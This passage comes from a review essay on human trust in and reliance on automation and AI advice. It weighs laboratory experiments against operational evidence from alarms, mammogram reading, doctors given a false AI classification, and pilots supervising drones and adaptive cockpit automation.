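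Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, gave nearly the opposite advice. In their first experiment, twelve student pilots kept a cursor on target with one hand while watching a traffic display for aircraft on a collision course. Each pilot worked for three hours over two days and earned $9 an hour. A new aircraft appeared every ten seconds, and more than half were on a collision course. An alert classified 75 per cent of the aircraft correctly, with ten false alarms and ten misses per 80 aircraft. A second experiment kept the alert's accuracy at 75 per cent but had 16 false alarms and four misses per 80 aircraft.

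The pilots complied less readily with the alert when it gave more false alarms, as the cry-wolf effect predicts. Yet they judged conflicts more accurately and did better at tracking. Wickens and Colcombe had anticipated that slower responses might be more accurate, because two converging aircraft become easier to judge as they get closer. They concluded that miss-prone alerts are harmful and that designers have reason to accept more false alarms.

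Differences in the alarms may explain much of the disagreement. Even in the second experiment by Wickens and Colcombe, 42 of 58 alerts were true, or 72 per cent. In the false-alarm group of Dixon and colleagues, the alarm sounded on 72 of 80 trials and was right on 40 of them, or 56 per cent. A modest excess of false alarms may be worth accepting for fewer misses, but an alarm that sounds nine times out of ten gives little information. This explanation is a conjecture, since the two studies also differed in task, reliability and participants. Wickens and Colcombe also varied the balance of errors between two experiments rather than within one, so another difference between them might have contributed.

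Both studies found that false alarms weaken compliance in the laboratory, but neither gives designers a rule, such as "false alarms are worse," that holds for every alarm. Field observation is needed to tell whether false alarms also weaken compliance among people who have used an alarm for years.

### When an aid is worse than no aid

An aid that is often wrong can leave people worse off than if they had none. The usual estimate is that this happens below about 70 per cent reliability, where reliability is the share of cases the aid gets right. That estimate comes from Wickens and Dixon's 2007 synthesis of experiments. Wickens and Colcombe, citing that synthesis and another study, put the threshold nearer 75 per cent.

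According to Wickens and Colcombe, people may keep depending on an aid below the threshold even when they are free to ignore it and would do better without it. The false-alarm group in the study by Dixon and colleagues fits this account. These students had an alarm that was 60 per cent reliable, and they detected failures significantly less well than students with no alarm. Students whose alarm was equally reliable but missed failures did not differ significantly from the unaided group.

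A single reliability threshold for all aids is hard to defend, because the threshold should depend on how well people perform without help. The unaided students' d′ of 3.03 corresponds to getting about 93 per cent of trials right, if both kinds of error are equally common. An alarm that was right 60 per cent of the time gave them no useful information. Advice that is 65 per cent reliable could well help on a task that people get right only 55 per cent of the time.

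The percentage is also a poor guide to an alarm's usefulness when events are rare. At a base rate of 0.5 per cent, an alarm that never sounds is useless but right in 99.5 per cent of cases. At the same base rate, the alarm in the previous section's table is right in about 95 per cent of cases, although only 8 per cent of its alarms are true. Both pass the 70 per cent threshold, so it would be little help to a hospital choosing a monitor.

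### Experiments on AI advice

Experiments with AI systems mostly study how people use advice on single decisions, not how they supervise a running process. For example, a participant classifies a hotel review as genuine or fake, sees the AI system's recommendation, and can then change her answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, the April 2026 review of reliance measures, covers 22 such studies, and 20 of them used this sequence of answer, advice and revision.

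The sequence lets researchers distinguish good reliance from mere agreement. Suppose a participant is wrong at first on ten cases where the AI system is right, and switches to the correct answer on six. Her relative AI reliance, one of the measures in the review, is 60 per cent. Suppose she is also right at first on five cases where the system is wrong, and keeps her answer on four. Her relative self-reliance is 80 per cent. An older measure uses only her final answers. If she and the system independently make the same mistake, it counts as over-reliance, although the advice did not change her answer. Two studies that report "over-reliance" may therefore have measured different things.

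The procedure also has a drawback, because people who must commit to an answer before seeing the advice have already thought about the case. At work, the advice often appears together with the case, and a busy clerk may never form her own view. Only four of the 22 studies showed case and advice together, and some of those also used the usual sequence.

The studies in the review had 309 participants on average, about ten times as many as the experiment by Dixon and colleagues. Researchers can recruit this many people because they do it online. Twenty of the 22 studies used lay people or crowd workers, who do small tasks online for pay, and about half acknowledged this as a limitation. In seven studies, the researchers simulated the AI system.

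The review places only four of the 22 studies in critical domains, though it does not count low-stakes tasks directly. One of the four concerned medical diagnosis, two concerned drug prescription and one concerned the risk of reoffending. Crowd workers made the decisions in three of them. In the other studies, people identified birds, planned trips, judged film reviews or found their way through mazes, among other tasks. Some of these studies dealt with weightier subjects, such as loan approval, but the loans were imaginary and the crowd workers did not have to face the applicants they turned down.

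Using trivial tasks probably affects the results, because the review also cites evidence that people over-rely less when a correct answer is worth more to them. For example, they take more care over an email to their boss than over judging the mood of a stranger's tweet. Such studies may therefore exaggerate how readily people accept wrong advice when it matters, although workload in a real job could make people more likely to accept it.

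Attempts to improve reliance had mixed results. Designs that made participants think before accepting the advice helped, as did a second opinion. Explanations based on similar examples or on the features behind a recommendation had no clear effect in several studies, and the review notes frequent reports that explanations increase over-reliance. Nearly all of this research concerns one-off interactions. Few studies examine how reliance changes as a person gets to know a system or as the system changes.

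### Common features of the designs

Laboratory experiments are good at establishing cause and effect under the conditions they test. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh chose which participants used automation that varied in reliability and which used automation that stayed constant, so they could attribute the difference in detection to that variation. A railway manager who notices that some signallers check less than others can't isolate the cause this way, because the signallers also differ in workload, age and equipment quality.

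Laboratory findings hold for a narrow range of conditions. Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2025) note in *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* that an earlier review of 76 studies of people working with autonomous systems found that most were laboratory-based, with limited applicability to the real world. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) reviewed 133 studies in *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* and found little on how human-agent teams form or how they develop over the long term.

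Novices are sometimes the right participants. Pak and Rovira (2017) point out in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust* that the users of automation were once highly trained people in cockpits and process plants, but now anyone may have a car that helps with parking. An untrained student is a reasonable stand-in for the owner of that car, at least in the first week, but a poor one for an airline pilot.

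Researchers have long known that automation need not be either on or off. In *Effects of Shifts in the Level of Automation on Operator Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues discuss adaptive automation, which shifts work between person and machine as conditions change, as a way to keep the benefits of automation while reducing its drawbacks. Most of the experiments above, however, gave participants an aid or withheld it, or let them switch a single pump between two settings.

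The table sets typical laboratory values beside what the same or other sources report about operational work.

| Design feature | Laboratory value | Operational value |
|---|---|---|
| Experience | Undergraduates in Dixon and colleagues; non-pilots in Singh and colleagues | Highly trained users of flight automation and process control, according to Pak and Rovira |
| Time with the system | 50 minutes in Dixon and colleagues; two hours over four sessions in Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh | Daily work with route-setting software among the signallers whom Balfe and colleagues observed |
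| Frequency of events and errors | Events on 50% of trials and faulty aids wrong on 40% in Dixon and colleagues | Rare hazards in many settings, and well over half of alarms false in some air traffic control systems, according to Wickens and Colcombe |
| What the person stands to gain or lose | $9 an hour plus bonuses in Dixon and colleagues; 2,460 yen a session in Jieun Lee | Legal and ethical accountability in fields such as healthcare and aviation, according to Wang and colleagues |
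| Settings of the automation | Pump either manual or automatic in Jieun Lee | Different levels of manual and automatic control in supervisory work, according to Jieun Lee |
| Number of people | One pilot at one display in Wickens and Colcombe | Pilots and controllers who increasingly share responsibility for keeping aircraft apart, according to Wickens and Colcombe |

In laboratory experiments, students who have never seen the system usually also work alone, for an hour, with an aid that fails every minute or two. Because these conditions tend to occur together, the original data cannot show which one was responsible if a result does not hold in a control room. Finding out takes experiments that change one condition at a time.

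## Experiments that test the effect of laboratory conditions

Radiology allows an unusually direct test of how laboratory conditions affect judgement. Hospitals keep both the image and the doctor's decision about it, so researchers can show the same doctor the same image again in a study and compare the two decisions. Most of these studies involve no automated aid, so they provide only indirect evidence about trust. But they test the ability to spot a rare problem among many normal cases, which users of an aid also need.

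### The same mammograms in the clinic and in the laboratory

In breast cancer screening, a radiologist looks at a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. *The "laboratory" effect* (Gur, Bandos and colleagues, 2008) compared the decisions that nine experienced radiologists made in a laboratory with the original clinical decisions. Each radiologist read some mammograms that she had judged earlier in the clinic and some that none of the nine had seen there. The comparison covered sensitivity, the share of cancers that lead to a recall, and specificity, the share of healthy women who are not recalled.

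On average, the radiologists did significantly better in the clinic than in the laboratory (P = .035). If the setting made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 3.5 times in 100. The radiologists also differed less from one another in the clinic (P < .01), which is surprising because a laboratory is supposed to keep conditions uniform. A researcher who uses the spread of laboratory scores to plan a clinical study may therefore recruit more readers than necessary.

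One possible cause is that the laboratory images were enriched, meaning that they included a higher share of abnormal cases than in the clinic. Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, put the incidence of breast cancer at about seven in 1,000 women. As with an alarm, the chance that a suspicious sign indicates a real problem depends on the base rate. If a faint shadow is five times as common on images with cancer as on images without, a woman whose image shows one has about a 3 per cent chance of cancer when the rate is seven in 1,000, but about a 63 per cent chance when a quarter of the women in the set have cancer.

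A radiologist who notices the enrichment should therefore recall some women she would send home in the clinic. She will catch more cancers but also recall more healthy women. This lowers her threshold for recall but doesn't change her skill, so enrichment doesn't readily explain why the radiologists did worse overall, unless they misjudged how far to lower the threshold.

The laboratory decisions also did not affect any patients, so the radiologists may have taken less care. Without the harm of a missed cancer to weigh against the distress of a needless recall, they may also have settled on different thresholds for recalling a patient, which would explain why they varied more.

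Soh and colleagues also point out that Gur's radiologists had computer-aided diagnosis, software that helps readers find suspicious areas, only when they read in the clinic. Part of the "laboratory effect" may therefore come from removing that aid. Because the aid, the mix of cases and the consequences all changed together, the comparison cannot separate their effects.

### Ten screen readers in New South Wales

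Soh and colleagues tried to keep more of these conditions the same. They used five years of clinical reports by ten expert readers in an Australian screening programme, who had a median of 19 years' experience, to build a set of 200 examinations for each reader from that reader's own cases. Five of the readers read their set twice, at least four months apart, once at their usual workplace and once in a laboratory with the same kind of workstation. The other five read theirs in the laboratory without the women's earlier mammograms, which readers normally use for comparison.

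In contrast to Gur's results, sensitivity tended to be higher in the tests than in the clinic, while specificity changed little. Neither difference was statistically significant, but a combined measure of accuracy was significantly higher in the test in four of the 15 comparisons between a reader's test and clinical decisions, and was never significantly lower.

Soh and colleagues consider several explanations. Australian standards ask clinics to keep recalls to 10 per cent of women at a first screening and 5 per cent afterwards, which may have made readers stricter about recalling women at work. But if readers had relaxed their threshold in the test, they should also have recalled more healthy women, and they didn't. They could not rule out effects from the high share of cancers, the artificial setting or the readers' knowledge that they were being evaluated.

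The choice of cases may also have raised the test scores. Each set was meant to contain ten cancers that the reader had found in the clinic and ten that the reader had missed but colleagues had caught, although five sets had fewer missed ones. Clinical sensitivity on these cases was therefore about 50 per cent by design. If a reader looks at the 20 cancers again and finds four of the ten she missed but overlooks two of the ten she found, she scores 12 out of 20, or 60 per cent, though neither her skill nor the setting has affected the result. Five other experts who read one of these sets found a median of 70 per cent of the cancers, so many of the missed ones were probably not especially hard to see.

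This selection effect makes the direction of the change hard to interpret, but the agreement between individual decisions is more informative. Soh and colleagues measured it with Kendall's W, which is 1 when two readings rank all cases in the same order. W was 0.72 between the clinic and the test at the workplace, 0.73 between the clinic and the laboratory, and 0.69 when the earlier mammograms were missing. The five other experts, who read one set twice under identical laboratory conditions, reached only 0.77.

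The researchers call this a reasonable level of agreement between laboratory and clinic. That is generous, because W is about 0.5 when two readings are unrelated. A W of 0.72 corresponds to a rank correlation of about 0.44, and 0.77 to about 0.54. However, the small gap between the two values suggests that most of the disagreement between clinic and laboratory comes from individual readers being inconsistent from one reading to the next, which would happen in any setting.

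### The room, the information and the pace

Comparing the five readers who took the test in both places isolates the effect of the room. Their agreement with their clinical decisions was almost the same in each. *Radiologist Self-training* also found no overall difference between places in a much larger comparison, which covered 562 readings of mammogram test sets by 335 Australian radiologists. Of these readings, 325 took place at workshops and 237 at the radiologists' own workplaces. The radiologists were apparently not assigned to a place at random, so those who read at work may have differed from those who went to a workshop. Still, moving a test to the workplace seems to change little as long as readers are still taking a test.

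The information people have seems to matter more. Boone, Halligan and colleagues (2011), in *Systematic review*, screened more than 11,000 abstracts for studies of how research conditions affect the reading of medical images, and kept 12. In one, by Meining, two doctors judged ultrasound recordings of possible cancers of the oesophagus and pancreas. They did worse in the research setting than in the clinic, but the gap narrowed when they received the patient information they would normally have had.

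Rutter's study of 27 mammogram readers found higher sensitivity and specificity in routine practice than in a test. According to Soh and colleagues, though, the readers had ultrasound and magnified images only in the clinic. A "laboratory effect" may therefore reflect missing information, since a doctor who does worse without the patient's history may be just as careful as in the clinic.

Background information can also mislead people. Boone and colleagues describe an experiment by Bytzer in which 129 doctors at a conference diagnosed cases from images of the stomach without knowing they were in a study. Two of the cases were identical but came with deliberately misleading background information. Only 23 per cent of the doctors gave the two cases the same diagnosis. An experimenter who removes background information to test eyesight alone also removes this source of error, and may overestimate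 how well people will do at work.

Laboratory sessions also tend to pack cases closely together. Burnside studied a clinic that introduced such batch reading into its ordinary work, with five radiologists and about 9,500 mammograms. The share of women recalled fell from 20.1 to 16.2 per cent, while the cancer detection rate did not change significantly. Both ways of reading were used in ordinary clinical work, so a laboratory session that resembles one clinic's working day may differ greatly from another's.

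None of these studies put the participants in danger. A pilot or driver who trusts a faulty machine may be hurt, whereas a radiologist who does so endangers only the patient. Comparing rooms in a hospital therefore can't show how fear for one's own safety affects trust.

### How often something goes wrong

Boone and colleagues found only three studies that varied the base rate. In Egglin's study, six radiologists looked for blood clots in images of lung arteries. When the share of abnormal cases rose from 20 to 60 per cent, sensitivity rose from 60 to 75 per cent. This suggests that laboratory studies with frequent events would overestimate the share of events that people catch when events are rarer.

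The other two, by Gur's group, had 14 radiologists look for abnormalities in chest X-rays, with base rates from 2 to 28 per cent. Accuracy did not change significantly with the base rate. One reason may be that the researchers told the radiologists to treat the images as screening cases, which could have led them to expect few abnormalities whatever the actual rate. The range was also lower than Egglin's. Even so, the lowest rate, 2 per cent, is nearly three times the incidence of breast cancer. Boone and colleagues also complain that the highest rates in these two studies are well below those researchers often use.

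These three studies varied how often there was something to find. In research on automation, how often the aid itself fails also matters. In the complacency experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, the automatic routine failed repeatedly during a session, whereas a system in operational use may go weeks or months without a failure.

An experimenter can get closer to field conditions by exposing each participant to only one failure of the aid. Each person then supplies only one observation, so a precise estimate requires many participants. If 20 of 40 participants miss the failure, the estimated miss rate is 50 per cent, with a 95 per cent margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way. Testing the same people on ten more failures would narrow the margin, but someone who has just seen the aid fail knows that it can, and will probably watch it more closely. The later trials would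 therefore measure how people work with a machine they know to be faulty, rather than how they respond to a surprise.

Laboratory results can misrepresent how often operators miss failures in operational use, in either direction. Repeated failures keep participants alert, so the laboratory may underestimate how often operators miss a rare one. But participants who have had a new aid for half an hour also lack an operator's knowledge of where it is likely to go wrong, so the laboratory may instead overestimate how often operators miss failures.

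### Students, cadets and older adults

Pak and Rovira gave the same task to 59 American undergraduates, 53 cadets at the US Military Academy and 36 older adults. The participants read 16 short stories about everyday technology and rated on a scale from 1 to 7 whether the character should trust the device. In one story, a weather radio warns a rancher of a storm that turns out to be over 500 miles away.

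The stories varied in whether the device worked well and whether it only gave information, like the radio, or also acted on it, like a pacemaker that adjusts the heart rate. The table gives the average trust ratings.

| Group | Reliable device | Unreliable device | Gives information | Decides or acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 5.6 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 4.6 |
| Cadets | 4.5 | 4.8 | 5.8 | 3.5 |
| Older adults | 5.0 | 4.9 | 5.0 | 5.1 |

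The students' trust depended on whether the device worked, but not significantly on what it did. The cadets' trust depended on what the device did, and its reliability made no significant difference. Neither factor significantly affected the older adults' trust. A researcher who tested only students would have found the strong link between reliability and trust expected from earlier laboratory work, while one who tested only cadets would have found no such link and concluded that people distrust machines that make decisions.

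An effect that was large in one group of participants was missing from another. The averages across all three groups, 5.1 for reliable devices and 4.3 for unreliable ones, obscure this because the 0.8-point difference between them doesn't describe any of the groups well.

The cadets were on average less than a year older than the students, so age doesn't explain the contrast. Pak and Rovira suggest that military culture teaches people to trust teammates and authority, and that cadets may treat a machine as a teammate. The study measured neither of these things, so the explanation is plausible but untested. Pak and Rovira also mention an earlier experiment in which civilian students working on a military task failed to adjust their trust to reliability, so the difference isn't simply a fixed trait of students and soldiers.

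Scores on a questionnaire meant to measure how prone people are to complacency would not have predicted these differences, because the three groups' averages were within one point of each other on a scale from 16 to 80.

Another weakness of the study is that each combination of conditions had only one story, with its own device, so a group's opinion of insulin pumps or online banking could be mistaken for an opinion of reliable or unreliable technology. The cadets, whose average age was 19, were also not experienced operators. Their ratings are better evidence of differences between groups of young people than of how years of work with a system would affect trust.

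### Doctors and a false AI classification

Studies of professionals test more directly whether expertise protects people from a machine's mistakes. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, recruited doctors through an online survey platform and asked them to decide whether to give each of 60 imaginary patients a new drug for an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classified half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and the other half as less sensitive. After each decision, the doctor learned whether the patient had recovered.

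The classification did not predict who would benefit from the drug. In the first experiment, 70 per cent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 per cent without it, whatever their label. The 105 doctors gave the drug to 89 per cent of the supposedly sensitive patients but only 56 per cent of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, although the correct answer was 50 for both.

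The average doctor had evidence that the "sensitive" label was misleading. About 19 of the roughly 27 "sensitive" patients she treated recovered, as did about 12 of the roughly 17 others she treated, so both recovery rates were close to 70 per cent. But she left only about three "sensitive" patients untreated, too few to learn how often such patients recover without the drug. This may be why her rating for them was too high, while her rating for the others, of whom she left about 13 untreated, was nearly right.

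In the second experiment, 70 per cent of patients recovered with or without the drug. The 118 doctors again gave it to more of the "sensitive" patients (78 per cent) than the "less sensitive" ones (37 per cent). On average, they saw about 11 "less sensitive" patients who took the drug and 19 who didn't, and both groups recovered at the same rate. Yet they rated the drug's effectiveness for "less sensitive" patients at 47, when the correct answer was zero, and lack of evidence can't explain this error.

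Vinas and colleagues conclude that doctors rely on a wrong classification just as other people do. Their experiments show that doctors make this mistake, but they included no lay group, so they cannot show that doctors are as likely to make it as lay people. The comparison is with 99 members of the public in an earlier experiment, reported in *The combined effect of patient classification systems and availability of resources* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2025). Those participants treated the same number of patients with the same recovery rates, but nobody told them that the classification came from an AI system. They also had a budget for the drug, which the researchers described as tight for some and ample for others.

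Members of the public with a tight budget saved the drug for the "sensitive" patients. Those with an ample budget, whose position was closer to the doctors', gave both groups of patients similar amounts. On this measure, the doctors followed the false label more than comparable lay people did. Vinas and colleagues raise the possibility that doctors are worse at questioning a classification, perhaps because their training teaches them to follow protocols. But the word "AI" or the mention of a surplus could also explain the difference. Only an experiment that randomly varies the label's source and the budget for both doctors and lay people could separate these explanations.

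The task also gave doctors little chance to use their expertise. They had no medical history, no symptoms and no colleague to ask, since the researchers wanted to keep prior knowledge from influencing the result. The task therefore tested how well people compare recovery rates as they go along, which medical training may not improve. An experiment that replaces lay people with professionals but keeps the artificial task can underestimate how much experience helps. On a ward, a doctor might well notice that a patient the software classifies as insensitive to a drug has responded to it twice before.

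### Ratings, decisions and proxy tasks

Researchers often replace the decision they care about with a proxy task that is easier to run and score. For example, to learn whether an AI system helps doctors treat patients better, they may ask volunteers to guess what the system will recommend, or ask people how much they trust it. A proxy is useful for choosing between two designs only if the design that does better on the proxy also does better in the real decision.

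In the experiment with members of the public, ratings and decisions diverged within a single task. Participants with an ample budget treated the two groups of patients about equally but afterwards rated the drug as significantly more effective for the "sensitive" ones. A researcher would have reported little influence of the false label if they had recorded only treatment, but a clear influence if they had recorded only ratings. Vinas and colleagues suggest that the ratings partly reflected what participants had read in the instructions.

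The doctors' opinions of the AI system were also a poor guide to their behaviour. In the first experiment with doctors, Vinas and colleagues asked them after the task how reliable they had found the classification, and the average answer was 3.65 out of 5. Doctors who rated it more reliable did not follow it significantly more closely when deciding whom to treat. Because of the timing, the ratings may reflect how the doctors looked back on their choices as much as what they thought while making them.

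Something similar happened in one of the chest X-ray studies that Boone and colleagues review. When abnormalities were rare, the radiologists were more confident that an abnormality was there, but no more accurate. If the researchers had used confidence as a proxy for accuracy, they would have wrongly concluded that the base rate affected diagnostic accuracy.

In these cases, whether an effect appears depends on the measure. This also affects Pak and Rovira's study, which collected only ratings of what somebody else should do. The cadets' high ratings for unreliable devices do not establish that they would keep using one themselves.

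### Does attention really decline?

The vigilance decrement is the decline in people's ability to notice rare events as they keep watching for them. It matters for automation because supervising a reliable machine mostly means watching for such events.

The experiments themselves might produce part of the decline. A participant in a laboratory watch usually has a dull task that somebody else chose, and cannot take a break or talk to anyone. If she also has nothing to lose, her performance may fall for lack of motivation, and the result may not apply to people whose work matters to them. But real monitoring can also be dull and lonely, and caring about the outcome may not keep a person alert. Health Imaging, a trade publication, reports that people who inspect similar images or objects for hours, such as airport baggage screeners and assembly-line inspectors, also tend to lose focus.

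A large trial in British breast screening, led by Sian Taylor-Phillips of the University of Warwick, tested whether this happens to professional mammogram readers. Diagnostic Imaging's *Effect of Order of Readings on Breast Cancer Detection Rate* (2016) lists 360 readers, including 186 radiologists. Two readers normally examine each woman's images. If both go through a batch in the same order, both are likely to be tired by the end. According to CancerNetwork's *Study*, the researchers reversed the order for one of the two so that they were most attentive at different points in the batch.

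Reversing the order made no difference to the cancer detection rate. Taken alone, this would be weak evidence against a vigilance decrement, because each reader can catch cancers that the other misses. Suppose that a fresh reader misses 10 per cent of cancers and a tired one 20 per cent, that their misses are independent, and that a cancer goes undetected only if both miss it. If they read in the same order, they miss 1 per cent of the cancers in the first half of the batch and 4 per cent in the second, or 2.5 per cent on average. If they read in opposite orders, they miss 2 per cent throughout, which is only half a percentage point lower.

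Even though fatigue doubles each reader's misses in this example, reversing the order catches only one more cancer in every 200. At seven cancers per 1,000 women, that is one more cancer caught for about every 29,000 women screened.

Health Imaging reports that the readers' accuracy did not decline as they went through their day. This result is more telling because it does not depend on how well two readers compensate for each other. However, 2 Minute Medicine's *Changing order of mammogram readings not linked to improved cancer detection rate* notes that settings and ways of working varied widely, and that the second reader sometimes knew what the first had found. Such variation can hide a small decline.

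If the decline is absent here, real consequences, professional experience and the nature of the work are all possible reasons. A mammogram reader constantly has new images to judge, while an operator who supervises a reliable system may have nothing to judge for hours. The trial's result therefore applies better to people who inspect one case after another than to people who wait for a machine to fail.

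## Simulated work with professional operators

Simulators let researchers study how experienced operators respond to a failing machine without endangering an aircraft or a patient. The operators bring trained habits to the task, and a good simulator gives them realistic displays and several jobs to do at once. Researchers therefore need fewer assumptions to apply findings to a fighter squadron when the participants are fighter pilots in a simulated cockpit than when they are students using a joystick.

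Some laboratory assumptions remain even when professional pilots are tested in simulators. A pilot in a simulator doesn't risk death. She has usually first used the automation that day, unlike pilots who fly with a collision-avoidance system every week. She also has no commander who will ask why she overrode the system, and no maintenance crew to tell her that it has been malfunctioning recently.

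### One faulty drone among four

Air forces want a single pilot to direct several drones. If a fault in one drone makes the pilot distrust all of them, she loses the benefit of the ones that work. In 2009, Keller and Rice found that errors by unreliable aids lowered people's trust in reliable aids too. Mator and Piper call this the contagion effect in *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems*, and other researchers call it the pull-down effect.

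*Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* (Dolan, 2024) describes an experiment in which Joseph Lyons of the Air Force Research Laboratory and his colleagues looked for the effect in thirteen current and retired fighter pilots. Each pilot flew six scenarios in an immersive cockpit simulator while supervising four drones. In four of the scenarios one drone made an error, and in the other two all the drones worked.

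Mator and Piper presented the design before results were available. The faulty drone lagged behind the formation and then corrected itself. If the pilot did not report the error within 20 seconds, an air battle manager pointed it out over the headset. At the end of each scenario, the pilot chose one drone to strike a ground target, which gave the researchers a behavioural measure of trust as well as ratings on a seven-point scale.

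The fault did not significantly lower the pilots' trust in the other drones, but they found the unreliable drone more mentally demanding than the reliable ones. Across drones, higher trust was associated with lower workload.

Dolan thinks the result suggests that experienced pilots can tell reliable drones from unreliable ones. That may be true, but no students flew the same scenarios, so the experiment can't show that experience explains the result. The simulator also made it easy to identify which aircraft was at fault, because the battle manager soon told any pilot who missed it. An operator who knows only that something in the system went wrong can't confine her distrust to the faulty component.

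It can be sensible for an operator to trust other aids less after one fails. Mator and Piper describe the ideal as trusting each aid according to its own reliability, since the performance of unrelated aids should not matter. But drones of the same model may run the same software. If one lags because of a programming error, the others may too, so a careful pilot should trust them less, whereas she has no reason to doubt them if the lag came from a bird damaging the engine.

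Lyons's team used only drones called SNAKE or only drones called LION in some scenarios, and two of each in others, with hints that their capabilities differed. A pilot who suspected a fault shared by one type would trust the other SNAKE less after a SNAKE failed, but would trust the LIONs as before. The mix of types made no significant difference to the pilots' attitudes or behaviour. Lyons told Dolan that this surprised him, and that the scenario may not have given the pilots enough reason to care which type they had.

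### Advice that is plainly right or wrong

Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, varied the quality of the advice much more. Fourteen military pilots and 14 people with little or no flying experience sat in an F-16 training simulator and directed four drones from a tablet mounted in the cockpit. In each of four missions of up to 15 minutes, they had to decide which of five signals came from real air defences and which from decoys.

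The tablet combined the drones' sensor readings into a confidence score for each signal. Under the mission rules, a score above 80 per cent counted as a recommendation to attack. Participants could also open each drone's readings and check the score themselves.

Trust averaged 3.82 out of 5 in missions where the recommendations were all or mostly good, and 2.37 where they were all or mostly bad. Participants also followed more of the recommendations and identified more signals correctly when the recommendations were good. To raise the workload, Scielzo and Lin made some fishing boats turn hostile in half the missions, and participants had to steer around them. The researchers suspect that avoiding the boats was too easy to make much difference.

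Participants learned after every decision whether they had been right. A pilot in combat may learn this late or never, so her trust would probably adjust more slowly to the system's accuracy.

Scielzo and Lin also conclude that the first few recommendations of a mission set the level of trust and that later ones hardly change it. This conclusion is less secure because their paper describes one of the four missions inconsistently. According to the results section, the mission began with three good recommendations, but in the design table all five of its recommendations are bad.

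The two researchers do not report whether accuracy affected the pilots' trust as much as the novices'. The pilots scored higher on a questionnaire about general readiness to trust technology (3.96 against 3.58 out of 5), but they were about 17 years older on average, so either age or training could explain the difference. Both researchers worked for CAE USA, which develops military training technology and paid for the study. One of the study's main aims was to validate a trust rating that CAE researchers had helped develop.

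### Trust ratings and the decision to switch automation on

Designers who measure trust usually hope it will predict how people will use a system. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, tested whether it does at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory. Their 17 active-duty Army aviators had flown almost 2,200 hours on average, but the task was a desktop program with a joystick and a mouse. The aviators had to track a target, manage resources, monitor a system and handle radio communications at the same time.

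Participants could switch on automation for any of the four tasks at any time. The program also prompted them to do so when their performance on a task fell below a threshold. The automation was 70 per cent reliable in two of the four trials and 90 per cent in the other two.

The aviators used the automation about equally at both levels of reliability. Those more inclined to trust automation in general also gave higher trust ratings after the trials (p = .047), but neither this inclination nor the ratings predicted how much they used it. Use varied with the kind of task. Without a prompt, the aviators handed over resource management in 59 of 68 cases and tracking in 51, but communications in only 25 and system monitoring in 24. They were more likely to accept a prompt when they rated their workload high.

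This pattern fits Lee and See's account, in which workload and circumstances affect whether people act on their trust. It also suggests that questionnaires may not reliably predict behaviour in a cockpit.

Ranes and colleagues suggest that reliability made no difference because both levels seemed good enough to the aviators. Alternatively, the aviators may not have been able to tell the levels apart, since each trial lasted only about five minutes. If the automation takes ten actions in that time, an aviator can expect three mistakes at 70 per cent reliability and one at 90 per cent, but in about one trial in seven the less reliable automation will make no more than one mistake. Reliability was much easier to judge in Scielzo and Lin's study, where participants had runs of advice that was simply right or wrong and a report after each decision.

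Ranes and colleagues also found that task scores rose by about one point for every 10 per cent more automation use, while perceived workload did not fall. They attribute the higher scores to the automation, but the aviators chose when to use it, and those who were good at handling the four tasks together may also have been quick to delegate.

Flight hours did not predict the scores. With 17 people, this is only weak evidence that the program makes little use of what aviators learn by flying.

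The aviators also spent less time with the automation than the students in some of the classic experiments. Their four trials lasted about 20 minutes in total, roughly the time complacency took to appear in the experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh. The Army study could have ended just as its aviators were starting to become complacent.

### Who decides when control changes hands

In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues tested 24 Army aviators on a newer version of the same program. The software estimated each aviator's workload from the combination of tasks on the screen. When the estimate crossed a threshold, the program either suggested handing a task to the automation (voluntary handover) or took the task over (forced handover). In half the sessions, an extra panel made the system more transparent by showing the workload estimate and the thresholds.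 Each aviator worked for ten minutes under each of the four combinations of handover type and transparency, and the automation's reliability stayed at 80 to 85 per cent.

On a combined measure of trust, voluntary handover did better than forced handover (p = .002). The extra panel made no significant difference (p = .098). The combined measure included seven measures, among them two questionnaire scores, the share of time the automation was on, and how much the aviators looked at each task while it was automated.

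Only one of the seven differed significantly on its own after the researchers corrected for multiple tests. After forced handovers, the aviators spent an average of 33 per cent of their viewing time on the resource task while the automation was running it if they had the panel, and 18 per cent if they did not. After voluntary handovers, the averages were 14 per cent with the panel and 12 per cent without it. The questionnaire scores did not differ.

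Vogl and colleagues treat looking less at the automated task as a sign of greater trust. But a person whose task has suddenly disappeared may look at it just to find out what happened. Since the automation performed at only about 80 per cent, some checking was also justified. An aviator who hardly looked might have been complacent, but she would score high on trust by this measure.

The program also paused at unannounced moments to question the aviators about the situation, and they scored higher on comprehension after voluntary handovers (0.82 and 0.85 out of 1) than after forced ones (0.57 and 0.70). Part of this advantage may come from the questions themselves. One example the researchers give is which tasks had been automated in the previous round, and anyone who had flipped the switches herself would find that easier to answer.

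Vogl and colleagues recommend hiding the explanatory panel during demanding phases of flight because, they say, it raised workload and hurt multitasking. Their published averages seem to contradict this. The multitasking score, which they describe as better when higher, was 0.76 and 0.83 with the panel but 0.62 and 0.64 without it. The aviators also anticipated what would happen next better with the panel (0.54 and 0.72, against 0.21 and 0.36), although the paper's text reports the opposite. The panel made no significant difference on the two scales the aviators used to rate their own workload. Unless the signs or labels in the published table are wrong, the case for hiding the panel is weak.

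### What a dozen experts can and cannot show

Pilots are scarce and their time is expensive, so most of these samples are small. The table shows roughly what size of effect can be detected with such samples, assuming a simple comparison of two averages at the usual 5 per cent significance threshold. The published analyses are more complicated, but the orders of magnitude should be similar. Effects are expressed in standard deviations of the individual changes where each person experiences both conditions, and of the individual scores where two groups are compared.

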